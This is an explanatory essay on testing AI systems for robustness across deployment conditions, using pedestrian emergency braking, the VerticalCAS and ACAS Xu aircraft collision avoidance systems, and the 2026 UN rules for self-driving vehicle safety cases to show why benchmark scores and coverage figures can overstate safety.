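# Testing the robustness of AI systems across their deployment conditions, and arguing that the coverage is sufficient

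## Why benchmark scores do not show robustness in deployment

Robustness testing checks whether an AI system keeps behaving acceptably when its operating conditions change. Much of the reasoning behind it comes from engineers who had to vouch for the software in aircraft and nuclear plants, and evaluators now apply it to image classifiers, self-driving cars and chatbots. Most published results about AI systems, however, come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an agreed method of scoring. A benchmark score is an average over the items its makers chose to include. That average depends on the mix of conditions in those items, and users meet a different mix.

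Pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a feature of most new cars, shows the problem on a small scale. A camera, a radar or both detect a person in the road, and the car brakes if the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, tested these systems on a track in daylight, and by the 2021 model year nearly half of those it tested earned its top rating. IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino then looked at nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (IIHS, 2022) reports that cars with the feature had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. In daylight, the odds of such a crash fell by 32%. She found no difference on unlit roads at night, though three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. She also found none on roads with speed limits of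 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

### The basic terms

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) quotes this description but has to narrow it, because no test could cover every circumstance. Developers must therefore state which circumstances they mean and what level of performance is sufficient. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) similarly asks "robustness of what?" and "robustness to what?". A more usable definition of robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving acceptably when its operating conditions change. A claim of robustness then has to specify the system, the behaviour, the changes and the pass mark. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that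 must keep a minimum accuracy when images carry random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test does not show that the classifier would also be accurate in fog.

The deployment range of a system is all the conditions in which people will use it, written down or not. For the braking system, it includes every road, time of day, kind of weather and style of clothing that its owners will encounter. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions the makers designed the system for. It might list speeds, road types and light levels. Use can easily go outside the ODD, for example when a driver turns into an unlit lane and the ODD covers only lit roads.

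Testers turn these descriptions into scenarios, which are sequences of events in a described setting, such as an adult stepping off the kerb at night and crossing the path of a car doing 25 mph. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for judging simulated driving tests, computes it by dividing each condition into bins and counting the bins that at least one test has hit. If lighting has five bins and the tests hit four, coverage of lighting is 80%. A coverage criterion specifies what testers must exercise before testing counts as complete. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses such criteria both to choose inputs and to decide when to stop testing.

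Test results then become evidence in a safety case, which the British Ministry of Defence's standard defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (reproduced in UK MOD's *Safety Case*). Because the argument is about a given environment, evidence from daylight tests supports only a claim about daylight. UN rules adopted in 2026 require a safety case for self-driving vehicles.

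### How the mix of conditions changes the average

A system's overall error rate is a weighted sum. Take each condition, multiply how often it occurs by the error rate in it, and add up the products:

overall error = Σ (frequency of condition × error in that condition)

Suppose a system has an error rate of 2% in ordinary conditions and 40% in a difficult one. If the difficult condition makes up 1% of the benchmark, the benchmark error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%. If it makes up 15% of cases in deployment, the error rate there is 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 40%, or 7.7%. Users then see more than three times the benchmark error rate, even though the system is the same.

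The ranking of two systems can flip as well. Let system B be slightly worse than A in ordinary conditions and much better in the difficult one:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ordinary conditions | 2% | 3% |
| Error in the difficult condition | 40% | 10% |
| Error on the benchmark (1% difficult) | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Error in use (15% difficult) | 7.7% | 4.1% |

A buyer who relies on the benchmark picks A and gets nearly twice the errors. The two systems have the same overall error rate when the difficult condition makes up about 3% of cases, so even a modest misjudgement of the mix can lead the buyer to pick the wrong one.

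There is evidence that rankings move in this way. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues of six benchmarks for AI agents. The rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. The analysis did not compare benchmarks with real use, but if the order of systems does not carry over from one benchmark to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to real use. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that on some benchmarks, certain model families owe their scores to a few subsets of the items, while others perform evenly across the set. It recommends publishing results by subset alongside the average. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, suggests making performance on the worst-served group one entry requirement for high-risk uses.

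Reporting the error for each condition separately is better than reporting only the average, because readers can then weight the errors by how often they expect each condition to occur. Those weights also depend on whether readers are counting all crashes or only deaths. The 27% benefit that Cicchino's study measured for emergency braking is an average over pedestrian crashes of every severity. The study measured no benefit at night on unlit roads, where more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). Someone who cares mainly about deaths should therefore expect a benefit of less than 27%, although the study did not estimate that figure.

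### Why nobody can test every combination

When the mix of conditions is uncertain, testing every combination is impractical because there are too many. Ten conditions with five values each, a coarse description of a road, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Running one test a minute without stopping would take more than 18 years, and an eleventh condition with five values would multiply the total by five. Each combination is also a cell, a set of value ranges such as "20 to 30 mph, light rain, dusk", and the situations inside a cell still differ. For driving, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calls the variety of scenarios within an operational design domain (ODD) theoretically infinite.

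In the braking example, the effect of lighting depends on clothing, so testers cannot test the two separately and add up the results. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests in which researchers drove three cars at 25 mph towards a dummy in different clothes under different amounts of street lighting. On low beams, the Honda CR-V did not slow at all for a dummy in white on an unlit road. It lost 95% of its speed with 10 lux of lighting, but only 62% with 20 lux, the level that federal guidance recommends. For a dummy in black the figures were 0%, 9% and 39%, so the results for white could not have been predicted from those for black.

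A coverage percentage means little without the criterion used to calculate it. If there are ten conditions with five possible values each, five well-chosen tests can include every value once. This gives 100% coverage of individual values but tests only five of nearly ten million combinations. *WM-Cov* also includes pairs of bins in its score because driving failures often arise when context and behaviour interact. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes drawing more tests from likelier conditions rather than covering all conditions evenly.

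### What a run of tests without failure proves

Sampling from the conditions of use has a great advantage, which is that statistics can then turn a clean record into a bound on the failure rate. Say a system fails with probability *p* on a test drawn at random from use. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs enough tests that a system as bad as *p* would survive them all no more than 5% of the time:

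(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the requirement becomes *n* ≈ ln(1/0.05)/*p*, or about 3/*p*. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same figure, and 46,000 for 99% confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) notes that assessors used the one-in-10,000 target for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain.

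Measuring rarer failures can take an impractical amount of testing. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving round the clock at 25 mph. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

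Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and, by the same arithmetic, the 275 million in about five months. The calculation is correct, but most cars in a fleet that large would already be in use by customers, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what developers could show before release.

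For some software, mathematical proof can reduce the number of test runs needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, consider a target of one failure in a billion runs, which takes three billion failure-free runs to show by testing alone. If a solver proves the program correct on all but a thousandth of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, three million failure-free runs on the remaining inputs are enough. Their tool handles deterministic programs with integer arithmetic, which are very different from a neural network that processes camera images.

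The bound also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet. The tests must follow the operational profile, the probability distribution over the conditions the system meets in use. Ray and Thakkar assume this distribution is known exactly and leave to future work the case where it must be estimated. Each test must be independent of the others, testers must notice every failure, and both the system and its use must stay the same. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. In that mode, the normal function routinely fails. If past inputs never included that combination, the record shows no such failures. If a new customer's inputs occasionally include it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect. Someone who tampers with a system can choose such a combination on purpose.

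Benchmarks usually break the assumption about the profile. In the earlier example, the difficult condition makes up 1% of the benchmark and 15% of use. If a different system passes 30,000 benchmark items without an error, only 300 of those items are difficult, and 300 clean tests support a failure rate below 1% in that condition. At 15% of use, that bounds the failure rate in use at 0.15%, or 15 in 10,000, which is fifteen times weaker than the headline claim. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to size tests for software that checks ages at shop self-checkouts. In an example with simulated age estimates, the formula gives test sizes of about 60, 600 and 1,500 under-age customers to support failure rates below 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The paper treats the formula as a rule of thumb, because a 17-year-old is harder to classify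 than a 12-year-old and the simulated test sets contain equal numbers of each age.

Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whose message Jones quotes, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume that neither the system nor its use will change. He still defends the calculation, because a claim that fails even under the most favourable assumptions was overoptimistic. That seems the right way to use it, since it is much better at refuting claims of safety than at establishing them.

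### Three gaps in a coverage claim

Testers can report full coverage and still miss a failure. The description of deployment conditions may omit a condition, the testers may skip a condition it includes, or their tests of a condition may not reveal a failure that occurs under it.

An omitted condition is the hardest problem to notice, because the coverage score does not change. The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. When the researchers added reflective strips in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing, neither the CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed at any light level, though the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in the institute's night test. This discovery would not have changed a coverage score computed over speed and lighting. Ladkin describes a program whose developers assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. When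 the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) splits the probability of failure into a part inside the intended scope and a part outside it, each weighted by how often such use occurs. Tests drawn from within the scope help estimate only the first part. If 1% of use falls outside the scope and the system fails there half the time, that adds half a percentage point to the overall probability of failure, however well the testing went.

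Recordings of real use help somewhat. If one in 10,000 situations is of a particular kind, there is only a 5% chance that 30,000 independently recorded situations will include none of that kind, by the same formula as before. Somebody still has to recognise the situation as new, and *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories* points out that coverage measured on predefined tags cannot detect a scenario that has no tag.

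A condition that was described but never tested is easier to find, because it is on the list. IIHS knew that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, but it initially rated pedestrian autobrake systems in daylight. After it added a night test, its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned a basic score or no credit.

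A system can fail within a condition that testers have counted as covered. Suppose testers in the clothing study had treated all street lighting up to 20 lux as a single interval and tried the reflective strips only at both ends of it. The Subaru Forester, by far the best of the study's three cars, stopped completely with no street lighting and again at 20 lux, so they would have counted the cell as covered. Yet at 10 lux it hit the dummy. More tests in each cell would make such a miss less likely, but showing a failure rate below 1% in every one of the 9,765,625 cells, with 300 failure-free tests in each, would take about 2.9 billion tests.

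## Covering every operating condition of an aircraft collision avoidance system

An aircraft collision avoidance system is one of a few systems with a set of operating conditions small enough for engineers to list every cell. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, estimates how soon the two will pass each other and, if they would pass too close, advises the pilot to climb or descend. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe an encounter with five variables, far fewer than a street scene needs. Engineers can therefore try to put at least one test in every cell, which would be hopeless for a car.

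### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversees aviation safety in the EU and certifies aircraft. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems work with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight.

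Under Objective DM-08 in the concept paper, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should confirm that its ODD and its data sets are appropriate. EASA lists activities that it expects to accept as meeting the objective, including verifying that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

EASA calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the operational design domain (ODD). The applicant specifies how much coverage is sufficient in its own data requirements. A data set is representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to the inputs the system will receive. The two requirements are in tension because a complete data set must include rare conditions, which must stay rare in the data for it to be representative. An evaluator who samples encounters at their natural frequency may never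 reach a very rare combination of conditions.

EASA suggests that one way to check completeness is to divide the input space into hypercubes (cells with one dimension for each operating parameter) and count the data points in each. It expects applicants to assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

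None of this is binding yet. EASA states that the concept paper is not definitive guidance, although the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA issued its first proposal for detailed AI specifications on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). This proposal sets general standards, and a second will apply them to individual areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but it had not appeared when AVweb reported. In June 2026 EASA also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

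### Dividing the conditions into cells

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for meeting the whole-ODD requirement. They write that EASA's guidelines mandate a demonstration of complete coverage, which overstates the legal force of EASA's concept paper. Their target is also stricter than EASA's definition of completeness, since they want at least one data point in every relevant cell, however unlikely its conditions.

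They try the procedure on VerticalCAS, a system under development as a successor to the Traffic Collision Avoidance System II that airliners carry today. They use its five input variables as the ODD:

| Variable | Range | Intervals | Width of an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 30 ft |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
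| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 1 s |
| Previous advisory | nine possible advisories | 9 | one advisory |

The procedure starts with grouping, in which engineers merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Stefani and colleagues skip this step because they have only five variables. They warn that grouping can hide distinctions that matter for safety, and they recommend checking it with a sensitivity analysis or by temporarily splitting the merged parameter.

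In the next step, dependency analysis, engineers identify which relationships follow from physics and which they can only estimate from data. They can delete a cell if physics shows that its combination is impossible or can never lead to a conflict. A probability model can only show that a combination is rare, which doesn't justify deleting its cell under a criterion that requires every cell to be tested. In VerticalCAS, the important relationships follow from the motion of the two aircraft.

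Engineers then turn these relationships into constraints. Stefani and colleagues use two, which can be called the altitude rule and the divergence rule. For the altitude rule, they count a conflict as a vertical gap of less than 100 ft at the closest approach. The intruder flies level in all their simulated encounters, so only the pilot's own aircraft can close the gap. Its greatest vertical rate is 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft per second, and in τ seconds it can close at most 53.3τ feet. A conflict is therefore possible only if the present gap is no larger than

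h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

where 1,500 ft is the edge of the ODD. With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 ft. An aircraft 900 ft from the intruder's altitude could not get within 100 ft of it in time, so the rule deletes that cell. The limit reaches 1,500 ft when τ = (1,500 − 100)/53.3, or about 26 seconds. With more time than that, a conflict can develop from any altitude in the ODD and the rule deletes nothing.

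The divergence rule deletes cells in which the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. The gap is growing in those cells, and Stefani and colleagues class them as non-critical.

After setting the constraints, engineers divide each range into intervals. They are supposed to choose narrower intervals where small differences matter more to safety. For this demonstration, Stefani and colleagues treat every part of each range as equally critical, so they use equal widths. They make the altitude intervals slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320. Engineers then compute coverage over the remaining cells. A script lists any empty cells, and engineers design new scenarios to reach them and compute coverage again, repeating this until every remaining cell contains at least one data point.

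### How much the existing tests covered

The table's intervals give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Before applying the constraints, Stefani and colleagues collapse the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical rate to a single interval each, which leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells. The altitude and divergence rules then reduce that to 76,416.

| Stage | Cells left | Share of the original cells |
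|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | 100% |
| After collapsing two variables | 192,000 | 0.35% |
| After applying the constraints | 76,416 | 0.14% |

The collapsing divides the number of cells by 288, while the constraints divide it by only about 2.5, which is the 60% reduction that the paper's abstract emphasizes. The argument for the smaller grid therefore depends mostly on the decision to ignore two variables.

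Stefani and colleagues then counted the cells reached by 1.97 million rows of simulation data from their earlier projects. The rows reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, with an average of about 305 rows in each cell reached. Of the 76,416 cells left after the constraints, the rows reached 2,001, or 2.62%, so the script lists 74,415 cells as untested. Nobody had designed the earlier simulations for coverage, so a low figure was to be expected, but it shows that the volume of data can be a poor measure of coverage. Successive rows from one encounter also describe nearly the same situation, so they are not independent tests.

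Coverage fell after the constraints were applied because they deleted more than two-thirds of the cells that the data had reached. This is probably because successful avoidance moves aircraft apart, so the simulated aircraft spend much of their time in states that the divergence rule removes.

The same data cover far less of the original grid. The intruder's vertical rate was fixed, so each of the 6,455 cells corresponds to at most nine of the original cells, one for each previous advisory. The data therefore cover at most 58,095 of the 55,296,000 original cells, or about 0.1%.

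EASA's concept paper also contains a much less demanding criterion. Under objective LM-16, EASA expects applicants to evaluate the trained model's performance with coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters. If that means every pair of intervals from two different variables, VerticalCAS has 19,280 pairs to cover, and each test covers ten of them. Altitude and time alone form 6,000 pairs, so testers would need at least 6,000 tests, but far fewer than 55 million. Pairwise testing could miss a failure that occurs only at a particular combination of altitude, vertical rate and time, which is the kind of gap Stefani and colleagues want to find.

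### Whether the deleted cells matter

Stefani and colleagues collapse the previous advisory because it does not describe the positions or motion of the aircraft, and they want to know whether the system gives appropriate advice for each encounter geometry. However, they explain that the previous advisory keeps successive advice consistent and prevents oscillation. It can only do that by changing the system's advice in otherwise identical situations. If the system told the pilot to climb two seconds ago, telling the pilot to descend now may be dangerous, even if "descend" would have been a sensible first instruction. A test in the same geometry with no earlier advice would not reveal that fault.

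The previous advisory can have a large effect. For ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft, developers trained 45 separate neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of time. If testers treated all five previous advisories as one condition, they would count a test of one network as a test of four others that they never ran.

Stefani and colleagues recommend a check for grouped parameters that would also suit the two collapsed variables, but they do not report applying it to either. Testers could run each remaining geometry with all nine previous advisories and see whether the advice changes. That would take 687,744 cells instead of 76,416. Even the original 55,296,000 cells would take only about 15 hours at a thousand simulated cases per second, so computing time is a weak reason for collapsing variables in a system this small. Stefani and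 colleagues present the case study as a demonstration of the procedure, and the simplification is reasonable for that purpose, but a submission to a regulator would need evidence that the advice stays the same when the collapsed variables change.

Collapsing the intruder's vertical rate is harder to defend as a statement about the ODD. The simulated intruders all fly level, but the ODD includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min. Complete coverage of the 76,416 cells would support a claim about encounters with level-flying intruders only. Both constraints depend on this simplification as well:

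- If both aircraft can change altitude, they can close the gap at up to 6,400 ft/min, or 106.7 ft per second. Stefani and colleagues point out that the altitude rule would then need the sum of the two rates. With 10 seconds left, the limit rises from 633 ft to 1,167 ft, and the rule stops deleting cells at about 13 seconds instead of 26.
- Suppose the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending at 200 ft/min, while the intruder descends at 2,000 ft/min. The gap is shrinking by 1,800 ft/min, yet the divergence rule classes the encounter as diverging because it uses only the own aircraft's rate.

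The divergence rule has a problem even when the intruder flies level, because an aircraft can change direction. An aircraft might be 300 ft below the intruder and descending at 200 ft/min, with 30 seconds to the closest approach. If it continues, the gap grows to 400 ft. If the pilot instead climbs at an average of 600 ft/min, the aircraft gains 300 ft and reaches the intruder's altitude just as the two meet. The divergence rule doesn't allow for a manoeuvre like this, but the altitude rule does, because it is based on the fastest possible approach whatever the aircraft is doing now.

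The altitude rule alone would leave 152,832 cells. The ranges for altitude and vertical rate are symmetrical about zero, so the divergence rule then removes half of these cells at every altitude and time, leaving 76,416 in the final grid. By the reasoning behind the altitude rule, a conflict is still possible from the removed cells. The paper's claim that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination therefore holds only if the aircraft keep moving apart.

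An aircraft that turns back towards the intruder enters a converging cell before any conflict. The divergence rule keeps that cell in the grid, so tests there would examine how the system responds after the turn. But the system itself may have caused the turn by wrongly telling a descending pilot to climb. It would have given that advice in a deleted cell, so no test would be required to look for the error. The grid also ignores the previous advisory, so testers could mark the converging cell as covered without ever trying it after a mistaken instruction to climb.

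### What one data point in a cell shows

Even if the grid contained all the right cells, complete coverage would not show that the system gives good advice, because a cell counts as covered once it has a single data point, whether or not the advice was correct. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Stefani and colleagues explain the difference using a model of software faults by Jeffrey Voas. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part of the program, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Putting a data point in a cell achieves only the equivalent of the first step. Stefani and colleagues suggest adding deliberate faults to the system and checking whether the tests in each region detect them. If the tests miss them, the region needs better tests, even though its coverage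 is already 100%.

Using more data points per cell would help, but supporting a failure rate below 1% in every cell would take 300 failure-free tests per cell, or about 23 million tests across all 76,416 cells. Testers would also need to know which advisories are acceptable in each cell before they could count failures.

Treating all cells equally also means that testers may spend most of their effort on conditions that almost never occur. Stefani and colleagues would address this by dropping very improbable cells if the certification authority agreed. Their measure applies only to the system's inputs, so it does not show whether the tests exercise the neural network's internal states evenly. The procedure also does not handle purely categorical parameters, which have no natural order or numerical scale, and this limits its use for systems whose conditions are mostly categorical.

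### Proving behaviour across a whole cell

Formal verification can check every point in a cell instead of a sample. Engineers specify a region of inputs and a property that the output must have there. A program called a solver then searches the region for an input that violates the property. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole region.

This is possible for many neural networks because they consist of simple units that output max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of *z*. Once the solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula that it can check exactly. A small example has one input *x* between 0 and 1, and an output that must stay above zero:

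output = 0.4 − max(0, *x*) + 2 × max(0, *x* − 0.5)

Tests at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 both give 0.4, so the two ends of the cell pass. The solver instead checks two cases, one with the last unit off and one with it on. When *x* is at most 0.5, the unit is off and the output is 0.4 − *x*, which is negative once *x* exceeds 0.4. When *x* is above 0.5, the unit is on and the output is *x* − 0.6, which is negative until *x* reaches 0.6. The network therefore fails between 0.4 and 0.6, and the solver can return *x* = 0.5 as a counterexample. If the designers replace 0.4 with 0.6 in the formula, the lowest output in either case is 0.1, and checking the two cases proves the property for every *x* in the range.

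Real networks have too many cases to check one by one. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of on and off. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that splits a unit into its two cases only when it needs to, and used it to check ten properties of ACAS Xu networks. They proved, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft using the system. The proof succeeded for all 42 networks on which they tested this property.

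Other properties gave different results. One required the network that takes over after a weak left turn advisory to either repeat that advice or report that the aircraft was clear of conflict when the vertical separation was large. The solver found an input for which the network did neither. Testers could miss this kind of fault if they treated all previous advisories as one condition. For another property, the solver ran out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

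Stefani and colleagues note that formal methods often struggle to scale to deep neural networks, which is a good reason to keep testing large ones. This is less of a problem for collision avoidance, where the networks are small enough that solvers have produced useful results. Engineers could also use a solver to prove a property across each cell on the list, instead of looking for a single data point in each.

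A proof about a single advisory still does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because the encounter continues after the pilot responds. To cover the whole encounter, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used solvers to find which advisories a network could give in each region of inputs. They then calculated every position the aircraft could reach by following those advisories, and repeated the process until the encounter ended. This method accounts for manoeuvres that turn a diverging encounter into a converging one. They proved that networks modelled on the ACAS X family were safe under stated limits on how the aircraft could move. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

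Every such proof depends on its premises. The engineers must have written down the right properties, and ten properties do not fully define good advice. The software on the aircraft must match the network that the solver analysed, including the way it rounds numbers. The sensor readings must be accurate within the margin the engineers allowed, and the pilot and the aircraft must respond within the limits used in the calculation.

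The proof must also include every variable that matters. The five variables in the VerticalCAS study describe only one intruder, so a test or proof for every cell would not cover an encounter with two. The variables also omit how quickly the pilot responds. EASA's concept paper uses "novelty" for data that is inside the ODD as written but would be outside it if the applicant had described the conditions properly, with at least one more parameter. It advises applicants to analyse such cases and, where appropriate, add them to the ODD.

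## The safety case that the 2026 UN rules require for self-driving vehicles

Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions in a street scene, so regulators of self-driving vehicles ask each manufacturer for a safety case that must argue, among other things, that the conditions it tested are enough. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum voted on the same rules twice, as UN Regulation No. 185 and as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, because the two versions fall under separate treaties with different members.

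### What a manufacturer has to provide

The rules apply to systems that can do all of the driving within their operational design domain (ODD). These include Level 3 systems, where a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 and 5 systems, which need no human supervision. According to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, published on Mondaq, the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and the manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case with evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real roads across the ODD. The draft rules also required manufacturers to show that each of these three kinds of testing is credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

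The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The system is subject to audit, and its obligations extend to suppliers and software developers. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD.

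The rules assume that the software does not change its driving behaviour by learning on the road. But manufacturers can update it, and after each update they need a reason to think the earlier test results still apply.

The rules contain few fixed tests. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the rules set no single performance threshold. Developers could tune their systems to a fixed list of tests, as they can to any benchmark. Without such a list, much depends on the quality of the manufacturer's argument and on the people who assess it.

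### Legal force, and the older EU regulation

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Parties to a 1958 treaty, including the EU, Japan and South Korea | Parties to a 1998 treaty, including the US, Canada and China | EU member states |
| Legal force | Binding | A model for national law | Binding |
| Vehicles | Levels 3 to 5 | Levels 3 to 5 | Fully automated vehicles in three kinds of use |
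| In force | Probably from the end of January 2027 | When each country adopts it | Since September 2022 |

After the June vote, Regulation 185 still has to pass an objection period before it enters into force. The UN notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). It enters into force on the day of adoption. Enough objections seem unlikely, since more than half of the 62 members voted and all of those supported the rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Once the regulation is in force, a manufacturer with an approval from one member will be able to sell the vehicle in the others without further approval.

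GTR 26 places no duties on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. The American road safety regulator NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party should start that process and must give written reasons if it finds it cannot adopt the rules. China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US is preparing voluntary guidance, and safety cases are one of the proposed topics. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

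The EU already had its own rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or while parking in a car park. Like the UN rules, it requires the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, but it is more prescriptive. It sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must consider, and its original text also sets some limits on driving. For example, a vehicle that has to stop itself because of a fault should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe.

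The UN and EU rules define acceptable risk differently. Under the EU's original text, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The UN's comparison with a competent and careful driver looks stricter, because some manually driven vehicles have tired or reckless drivers. The difference may be small in practice, because the EU also tells manufacturers to take careful driving into account when they set their acceptance criteria.

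In March 2026 the European Commission amended its regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated parking a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). It also changed several definitions to align them with the UNECE framework, according to its recitals on Europalov. Bennett Jones expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon.

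### From a verbal description to a single test

The coverage argument starts with scenarios, which engineers usually describe at three levels of detail. One example is a vehicle cutting in, which the EU regulation specifically requires automated vehicles to anticipate.

A functional scenario is a verbal description, such as "on a dry motorway in daylight, a slower car moves into the automated vehicle's lane just ahead of it". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values. These ranges and steps are only illustrative:

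| Parameter | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 60 to 120 km/h | 10 km/h | 7 |
| How much slower the other car is | 0 to 40 km/h | 10 km/h | 5 |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 50 m | 5 m | 10 |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 4 |

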